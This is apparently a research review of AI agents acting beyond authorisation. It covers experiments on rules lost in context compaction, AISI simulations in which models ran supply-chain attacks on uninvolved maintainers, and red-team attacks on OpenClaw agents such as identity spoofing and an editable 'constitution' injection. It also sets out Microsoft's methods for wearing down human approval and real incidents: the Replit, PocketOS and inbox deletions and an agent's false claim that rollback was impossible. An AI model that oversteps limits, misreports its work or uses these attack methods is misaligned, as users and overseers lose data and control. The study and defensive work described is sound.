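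Prompted by a report that an OpenClaw agent had deleted a user's email, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used an imitation inbox to test what happens after compaction. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted user told it to carry on but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

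Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). Most sessions that lost the rule still ended without deletions, since an agent may happen to behave well without it.

Chen found almost the same rate with a different method. Each of his nine tasks sets a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and the user later requests exactly what the rule forbids. He ran seven models, with 27 runs for each model in each condition. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. In a breakdown of five of the models, which also included runs where an attacker tried to get the rule removed, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases where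 the summary left it out and in none of the 90 where the summary included it.

Chen also tested whether GLM-5.1 broke the rule because the rule was missing or because the conversation was long. The model never broke the rule in a long context that still contained it. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in no runs when he put the rule back into the same summary.

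Compaction raised breaches of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but breaches of general safety norms by only 6. Models refuse to hand over a customer's social security number whether or not the context forbids it, because their developers trained them to, but no developer trained them to follow the lamp shop's £100 limit.

Chen's conditions were harsh. He forced very short summaries, and the rule survived 23% of the time with 15-word summaries but 88% of the time with 300-word ones. Every run also ended with a direct request for the forbidden action. His 30% is therefore a rate per forbidden request after severe compaction, and the rate per ordinary working day would be much lower.

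### Compaction with stronger models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often summaries keep a rule, using 15 different rules and conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average, and GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. Most of the other models were small or openly available. Summaries of shorter conversations kept far more rules, about 90% in one set of 10,000-token conversations. Users can also help a little by marking a rule as important or repeating it.

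Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran similar measurements on leading models during long programming tasks. In one test, the agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original program. The summary prompt told the model to include constraints that should persist. On average across all compactions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules, GPT-5.4 kept 41% and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%.

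More rules were lost as compaction was repeated, with an average of about one of the three missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Each new summary is based on the previous one, so a rule that has been dropped cannot be recovered. Some of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted most often and also lost the most rules. In real coding sessions, most instructions survived, but the summaries omitted rules about how to work far more often than descriptions of what to build.

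Losing the rules hardly affected the task scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the quality of the work. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but it can't recover the rules that way because they existed only in the conversation. A deployer who checks only whether the work gets done would therefore not notice that the rules were gone.

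The study doesn't show that the lost rules led to cheating, because in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have less reason to restate it in the summary. The evidence that lost rules change behaviour comes from the inbox experiment and Chen's tasks, which both used simpler set-ups and mostly weaker models.

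### Handing work to another agent

A handoff to another agent is nearly the same as compaction, because the second agent also starts from a summary. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, describes the result as "a handoff summary for another agent". One of Chen's experiments comes close to testing a real handoff, since one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. For each pair of models, the table gives the share of 15 runs in which the second model broke a company-specific rule.

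| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote summaries that kept the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in more than half of its runs. Chen concludes that the outcome depends on which model writes the summary, not on which model acts. This slightly overstates the result, because Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. But a deployer can't assume that an agent that tested well alone will stay within its rules when a different model writes its summaries.

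Notes that an agent stores for later sessions have a similar weakness. For example, a manager's approval of one refund without a return could become a note that such refunds are allowed. The review *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, tidying up the stored notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Labelling each note with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

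### Keeping the original wording

The same review suggests that rules disappear because a model rewrites the context, and that shortening it without rewriting is safer. Its evidence includes a study in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in that study left the original task prompt in place, so neither could have lost a rule in that prompt. Chen's results also count against the suggestion, because keeping only the most recent messages involves no rewriting but led to more breaches (38%) than summarising (26%). A method that kept the oldest message, which contained the rule, led to no breaches. The safest explanation is that a rule survives when the harness keeps its exact text.

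Harnesses can protect instructions from compaction in several ways. Many never compact the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of the context, and Chen found no increase in breaches when he put the rule there. The *RECAP* harness keeps the whole original task prompt. For rules that arrive later in the conversation, Chen's harness stored each one separately and reinserted it after every compaction. Breaches fell to zero in all seven models, and in a separate test on three of them, they still completed 99% of permitted actions. This works only for rules that someone can quote, and people never write down many of their expectations of an agent.

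A system that preserves rules also has to recognize them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to read every user message and add any rules it found to a running list. The list captured more than 90% of them. With the list attached to the summary, the acting model chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of cases, compared with about 54% without it, which is close to chance because there were only two options. The small model read only the user's messages, so it would have missed a rule in a policy document that the agent had looked up with a tool.

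When the researchers repeated the "don't act" instruction in the first message after compaction, the inbox agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. An approval prompt on the delete tool would have paused the agent for the user's decision in all 13 sessions, whatever the summary contained.

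## Controlled tests and red-team studies of staying within permission

An agent can have every rule in its context and still do more than its principals authorised. Researchers test for this in three situations: when the agent can't easily finish its task within the rules, when someone plants instructions in material it reads, and when it works for days among people who keep making demands of it.

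### Hard tasks and tempting shortcuts

ToolEmu (2024), an early test, used a language model to imitate an agent's tools, so dangerous calls had no real effect. Li and colleagues report that even the safest agent tested failed 23.9% of the time. The most common failures of this type are plain mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person. The models it tested are long out of date, and newer benchmarks test more specifically for agents that break a rule to reach a goal.

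One of these, ODCV-Bench, gives agents a performance target that competes with ethical, legal or safety constraints. If the lamp shop told its agent to settle 95% of complaints within an hour, the easiest way to reach the target would be to refund everyone. Li and colleagues report that leading models sometimes recognised that they were breaking a constraint and continued anyway.

Other benchmarks test whether an agent stops when it should. AgentAbstain pairs tasks an agent should carry out with variants it should leave alone. FeasiGen removes a tool the task needs and counts how often the agent continues anyway. But most tests don't measure stopping. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke audited, 87 recorded an overreach or a broken specification, and only 20 of those also treated a safe stop as a separate outcome. Many tests therefore give the same score to an agent that immediately reports that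 a task is impossible and one that keeps trying until it reaches the limit.

Agents seem much more likely to act without authorisation when they are stuck. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that agents coordinated with each other without authorisation about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. Agents may spend longer on tasks they can't solve, so part of this difference could come from the extra attempts.

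Serious overreach appears to be rare in ordinary work. For its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports 34 higher-severity flags for Astra and 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, or about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day with Astra would still see about six such flags a day, assuming its tasks resembled OpenAI's and Astra did not behave better in the simulation because it recognised a test.

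Socket also quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra, the newer model.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated security challenges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Astra and found the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Every scenario gave the agent a difficult security challenge and instructions that listed certain internal networks as in scope. The agent also appeared to have internet access, as if someone had left it on by accident. Most runs began from a compaction summary of earlier failed attempts.

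Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the result of each tool call, so the agent could not harm anyone. The researchers also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking.

The agent could get around the challenge with a supply-chain attack, by putting malicious code into software that the target uses. The software came from open-source projects whose maintainers had nothing to do with the exercise, and nobody had asked the agent to attack them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which the researchers ran on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a fake identity, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

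The article's title fits only part of the experiment. In the main runs, the instructions listed what was in scope but didn't expressly forbid everything else. The researchers then added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios in which Astra had overstepped most often in early testing. Runs in which Astra acted against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

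One sentence therefore prevented most of the overreach, which supports the argument that written rules often work. But an 8% failure rate is far too high for a ban on attacking strangers. With only 49 runs, the true rate for these scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action at least once in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No human was there to answer, and the harness replied to every question with the same automatic message, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that it was probably automatic.

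A deployer would want the agent to ask, so this failure is partly due to the harness. AISI used a standard automatic message, and other unattended agents may receive something similar. A deployer could change the message to state that nobody is available and that the agent has no new permissions. The experiment did not test whether this change would work, or whether Astra would have obeyed a person who refused.

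### When the agent knows the action is harmful

In July, during an AISI test on the live internet, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people. An obvious explanation is that the agent didn't realise the people were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, starting from the record of the AISI test.

The researchers edited the agent's compaction summary from just before the attack. Each edit added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise. In some runs with the edited summary, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. In others, they let it continue its task in a simulation.

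With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

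A deployer therefore has to test how an agent will behave by giving it a task and checking what it does, not by asking it about the policy. The lamp-shop agent might answer every question about refunds correctly and still refund the intact lamp when a customer's complaint is hard to settle.

### What these simulations imply for deployment

AISI ran the test with the classifiers off, so it measured how often the model attempted an attack, not how often an attack would get past OpenAI's protections. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. If they blocked 95% of the attacks, for example, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 1.5%. But a cyber classifier is designed to detect hacking, and it would not flag an agent that refunds the wrong lamp or deletes the wrong email. The deployer of an ordinary business agent therefore needs other checks.

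The simulation could have biased the results in either direction. Astra found real errors in the simulated environment, and Souly and colleagues believe its awareness of the simulation may have caused some of the attacks. A model that thinks the maintainer is fictional has less reason to hold back. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test.

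They argue that evaluators should still treat attacks in a simulation as important evidence, because models also claim to be in simulations when they are not. Mythos 5 described the real people it targeted in July as simulated. One of its reasons was that it inferred the maintainer was also an AI, because the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for a coding agent. Human programmers who use coding agents also keep such files. If a model can convince itself that nothing is real, that belief does not protect the people its actions affect.

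The scenarios were also not typical. AISI's instructions for writing them listed a very hard task, earlier failures and an open route to the internet as the conditions likely to produce overreach. The 29.2% figure is therefore compatible with one serious flag in 1,600 ordinary coding tasks. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra never went beyond its authorised target. Li and colleagues compared four safety tests and found no agreement between their rankings, which suggests that such contradictions should be expected. A deployer would learn more by testing the agent on its own hardest tasks, with the permissions it will really have.

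Agents that try to overstep are also getting harder to contain. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The test measured skill, and the agents had permission to attack the network, but they also exploited a router misconfiguration to reach protected services directly, which AISI had not intended. A model this capable may escape a sandbox that has one overlooked fault.

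### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Li and colleagues conclude that agent-safety benchmarks focus more on outside threats, such as an attacker's instructions, than on problems that start with the agent. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email, a support ticket or an image. An attacker can also hide them in a connector's tool descriptions, which the harness puts into the model's context. A malicious connector can therefore influence the agent before the agent calls any of the connector's tools, and may change how the agent uses tools from other connectors.

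In InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 followed planted instructions between 24% and 47% of the time. Models have changed a great deal since then. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a deployer can't infer from that comparison how often either model fails.

Even an exact failure rate on a fixed set of attacks would understate the danger from a skilled attacker. If an agent obeys one of 100 planted instructions 90% of the time and never obeys the other 99, its average failure rate is 0.9%. But an attacker who experiments until they find the one that works will succeed 90% of the time. Developers can also train a model to resist every attack on a published list, while attackers can study the agent's responses and write new attacks.

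OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 exercise in which experts from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web for its user. They found two ordinary software vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's protections made these unusable. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in.

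The 50% figure is more than a year old and is the success rate of a single, carefully built attack. But testing with a list of planted sentences would not have revealed the weakness, because the attack depended on faults in the product as well as in the model. Automatic reviewers that read the attacker's text are vulnerable to injection, so researchers test them for it too.

### Two weeks among people and other agents

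In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents and let attackers improvise against them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and access to a Discord server, where it communicated with its owner, other researchers and other agents. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. By default, the harness woke each agent every 30 minutes to check for work.

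Each agent had one owner with authority over it. The other participants had no such authority and were invited to break the agents in any way they could think of. The study describes eleven main cases and five more in which the attack failed or the agents behaved better than expected.

The agents carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, even when they came from strangers. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed a list of recent emails. Ash sent him details of 124, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number from its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the social security number, bank account and medical details.

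**False identities.** A researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the user ID was different and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave him administrative access. In a later test, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its entire contact list an invented accusation against a named person.

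**Drastic remedies.** Someone other than its owner gave the agent Ash a secret and pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup, after asking the requester rather than its owner for confirmation. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

On another occasion, Ash published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them rejected each apology and demanded more. Ash removed the names from its memory, showed him the changes and eventually agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its whole memory file. The owner reversed Ash's decision to leave with a single message.

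When a researcher asked the agent Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs that would have run forever and reported that the setup was complete. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In another case, ten emails with large attachments put an email server out of action, and the agents didn't warn the owner that their storage was filling up.

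A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added "holidays" with their own rules, and Ash followed them by trying to make other agents shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash then shared the link with another agent unprompted, which could have spread the attack.

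This was a prompt injection that took time and some conversation. In the same study, another researcher tried more than 14 variations of familiar injection methods, including encoded text, instructions inside an image and fake system commands. The agent rejected them all, so it would have scored perfectly on a fixed test made of those attempts.

The agents resisted other attacks too. One refused to forge the sender of an email. Another refused to alter stored emails directly, even though it had the technical access. Two agents rejected a message claiming that someone had stolen their owner's account, but they checked the claim by asking the account that might have been stolen. One agent also taught another to download research papers, and later warned it that a researcher was making suspicious requests of them both.

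In one of the eleven cases, the company that hosted Kimi K2.5 repeatedly cut off an agent's answers about politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error". The owner had authorised the task, and there was no attacker or overreach, but a supplier further along the tool chain prevented the agent from finishing it.

The study gives no failure rates, and the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several people had failed with the display-name trick before one succeeded. The software was new and unreliable, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run, so people started most of the agents' actions themselves. The study is therefore better evidence about agents under constant human pressure than about agents working alone for days.

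Some of the damage came from the permissions the agents had. An agent without unrestricted command access could not have wiped its email setup or left programs running forever. A harness could also check the user number before accepting an order as the owner's. Shapira and colleagues distinguish such engineering faults from deeper problems such as prompt injection.

### What Microsoft's red team found

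Microsoft has tested agents already in use, so its findings are more relevant to deployers than those from a laboratory prototype. In April 2025, the company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, published a list of ways agents fail, based largely on interviews and predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* revised the list in June 2026, after a year of attacks on deployed systems.

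The revision added seven types of failure. Three involve misleading the agent about what it should do:

- An attacker replaces the agent's goal with one that looks like part of the task.
- Material introduced early in a session distorts its later decisions.
- Hidden text or images on a screen contain instructions for an agent that operates the computer visually.

Two more failures come from outside components: malicious instructions in tools or prompt templates, and the abuse of connectors through MCP. The others occur when an agent accepts another agent's false claim to have certain permissions without checking it, and when an agent reveals details of its own tools and safeguards. Microsoft's testers often got those details just by asking, and many of their most damaging attacks depended on them.

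Planted instructions were the most reliable form of attack. They were especially effective when the agent saved them to its long-term memory, because one success could then affect every later session. This matches the constitution attack on Ash. A success rate per session can therefore understate the risk, since the agent may keep following the instruction long after the attacker has gone.

The testers most consistently exploited weaknesses in human approval. They sent reviewers so many requests that the reviewers stopped reading them, or took advantage of systems that let the model decide whether to ask for approval. They also split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. In some attacks, nobody had to approve anything after the agent started work. Microsoft describes these patterns as frequent but gives no rates, so a deployer can't use them to compare products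 or estimate how often its own reviewers would miss a harmful action.

Microsoft recommends that fixed rules, not the model, decide when to request approval. It also recommends that the harness write the approval request from the tool call instead of from the agent's description of it, and that the reviewer see all the parts of a combined action. In the lamp shop, two refunds of £60 would each pass under the £100 limit, but together they return the full £120. To catch this, the harness would have to add up the refunds on an order before deciding whether to ask a member of staff.

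## Case reports of actions the deployer had not authorised

Researchers who test an agent have a record of every step, but after a real loss, the person who suffered it and the company whose product failed often give conflicting accounts. The reports of four cases are detailed enough to trace events from the original task to the repair.

### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported that month.

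The project was under a "code and action freeze", which is supposed to prevent any change to the live system. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had also been told repeatedly not to change anything. The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without touching the code. Customers would have little need for that mode if a freeze already blocked the agent's commands.

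Masad also wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. This means the agent was working where programmers try things out, but it also had access to the live data. Fortune did not identify the credential that gave it this access.

Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, and nobody has described an approval prompt he could have refused. Replit had the best opportunity to prevent the loss much earlier, when it decided how to connect its agent to customers' databases.

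The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. This was false, and he recovered the data himself, but he might have given it up if he had believed the agent. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the deletion.

Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and improved its rollback system. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that he did so only out of goodwill.

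### Kiro: an outage with a disputed cause

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. Wang and colleagues say the original task was to fix a bug. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the service interruption lasted 13 hours.

According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer whose access the agent used had "broader permissions than expected". It is less clear whether the agent bypassed a required approval from a second person. Wang and colleagues write that it bypassed a two-person sign-off required for production changes, but Amazon lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among the safeguards it added afterwards. If this kind of access needed no review before the outage, the procedure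 lacked a check for the agent to bypass. In either case, the first good opportunity to stop the agent was before the change ran, when a second engineer could have seen that a bug fix involved deleting an environment.

Amazon rejects the claim that its agent caused the outage. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. The Decoder identifies the region as one of two in mainland China. Amazon also says it received no customer inquiries about the outage.

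In its public reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the Financial Times and its sources. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements can be true only if the second incident happened outside AWS.

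The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The permissions were too broad, as Amazon says, and the agent chose a drastic repair that they allowed, deleting the environment. An engineer with the same access could have done the same. A deployer needs to know how likely an engineer would have been to choose that repair for a bug, but Amazon has said only that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. As GeekWire notes, Amazon sells such tools, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions.

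*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a later dispute over the causes of a series of Amazon outages. Internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. The documents don't settle what happened with Kiro, but they give another reason for caution because they suggest that Amazon's staff did not always describe causes as its public statements did.

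### OpenClaw: an inbox and four messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

She then pointed the agent at her real inbox. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The task only required reading her email, but the agent was running on her Mac mini and also had access to delete messages.

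A screenshot of the conversation shows that Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. In a note attached to one command, it proposed to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

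Her explanation fits the later inbox experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in which most deletions followed the loss of a similar instruction. The list of emails to keep also suggests that Yue's agent had retained part of its task.

Yue was less certain about what had happened than many headlines suggested. She had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but said in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she might have missed one. A leftover instruction could have made the loss of her restriction more dangerous.

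Compaction alone also does not explain why her messages failed to stop the agent, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot is consistent with both explanations. In either case, the remedy for a deployer is a stop control that ends the program without relying on the model to read a message.

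It is unclear how many emails were deleted. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200, Fortune reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and the posts that Willison reproduced give no number. The agent wrote in its note about trashing emails, so Yue may have been able to retrieve some, but none of these reports describes a recovery or a later fix to OpenClaw.

Yue called her decision a "rookie mistake", though it is an easy one to make. She had tested the agent first, but on an inbox too small to trigger compaction, so even more weeks of successful testing would not have revealed this fault. A better trial would have used a copy of the full inbox.

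### PocketOS: a token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a mismatched credential and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 24 April 2026.

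The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post he wrote while the data was still missing. The agent searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the production volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

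Two sets of written rules applied to the agent, Cursor's own and those PocketOS had added for the project. The rules, as the agent later quoted them, banned destructive commands in git (a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user requested them.

A person watching the session could have stepped in at any point from when the agent began looking through unrelated files for a token until it sent the request. Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before it ran commands, so it is unclear whether that safeguard failed or he had switched it off. Once the request reached Railway, nobody could stop the deletion, although Railway would have waited 48 hours before carrying out the same deletion if it had been requested through the dashboard.

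The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment system continued to bill some new customers who were missing from the restored database.

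Railway then recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said his team had needed 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. The backups had survived. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explained that the company keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, even for customers who have set up no backups. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

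Railway changed its API, the interface programs use to send it requests, so that deletions made through it now also wait 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make clearer to customers what each token allows.

These changes protect against the deletion of a whole volume, but an agent can also empty a database without deleting the volume. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data in this way asked for the same data recovery as PocketOS. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of volumes.

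### Cases with less detail

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began to destroy the live version, including a database with years of course data. Nolan traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts, but Grigorev had let it both make the changes and carry them out. He recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Even a careful model might have deleted the data, because its setup lacked the information it needed.

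An engineer at Meta followed an agent's advice and exposed sensitive user data to employees who had no right to see it, according to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, which attributes the breach to human error. An employee who carries out whatever an agent recommends does not give the deployer an independent check. Because the engineer performed the harmful action, the outcome would have been the same even if the agent had had no access to the data.

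An OpenAI model built for long tasks posted publicly on GitHub, against its instructions. The instruction was not enough to keep its work private because the model evidently had the technical means to post. The outcome alone does not show whether the model had lost the instruction or ignored it.

The most recent of these cases, and the weakest, dates from October 2026, when the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* says that the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, and that Aftonbladet put the lost work at several hundred days. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edit had failed.

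TV4's explanation changed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* (in Russian). The broadcaster first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted independently, and finally TV4 announced that an investigation had blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. "The human factor" could include an employee who gave an agent too much access, but TV4 has kept the details private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. This case is not yet good evidence about agents, because the reports that an agent deleted the season rely on anonymous sources and the investigation is unpublished.

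### Which losses each case shows

| Case | Lost context | Excess permission | Lost oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Kiro | Unclear | Yes, and Amazon agrees | Yes |
| OpenClaw inbox | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| PocketOS | Possibly | Yes, and Railway agrees | Yes |
| Grigorev | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta engineer | Unclear | No sign of it | Yes, nobody checked the advice |
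| OpenAI and GitHub | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Television edit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Excess permission is the easiest of the three to establish. An agent that deleted a database nobody wanted deleted had more access than it should have had, whatever led the model to do it. Lost context is much harder to prove because it depends on the exact text the model could see just before it acted, and none of the accounts of the four main cases includes that text. For example, the PocketOS agent may have lacked the information that the volume held production data, but the only direct evidence of this is its own later statement.

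PocketOS had no time to react once Railway received the request, whereas Yue noticed the problem while it was happening but could not make the agent stop. Wang and colleagues classify these oversight failures separately, as "no timely intervention" and "intervention or handoff failure". A faster stop button would have helped Yue but not PocketOS, which needed a check before the deletion or a way to undo it.

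Lemkin, Yue and Crane all chose to tell their stories on social media, so the table cannot show how common each loss is.

### What an agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed when it should have checked, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane called this a written confession and treated it as proof that the agent knew its rules and broke them. Darren Guccione, who runs the company Keeper Security, told ITPro that the explanation was "revealing".

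But the model produced this reply as it produces any other text. The harness added Crane's question to the context, and the model wrote an answer that fitted the question, the rules and the record of events. It could reread its earlier tool calls and any working text the harness had kept, but it could not inspect the computation that had led it to send the request. Its account of its reasons was therefore an inference from the record, much like one an outside reader might make. A different model given the same transcript could probably write an equally convincing confession to a deletion it had no part in.

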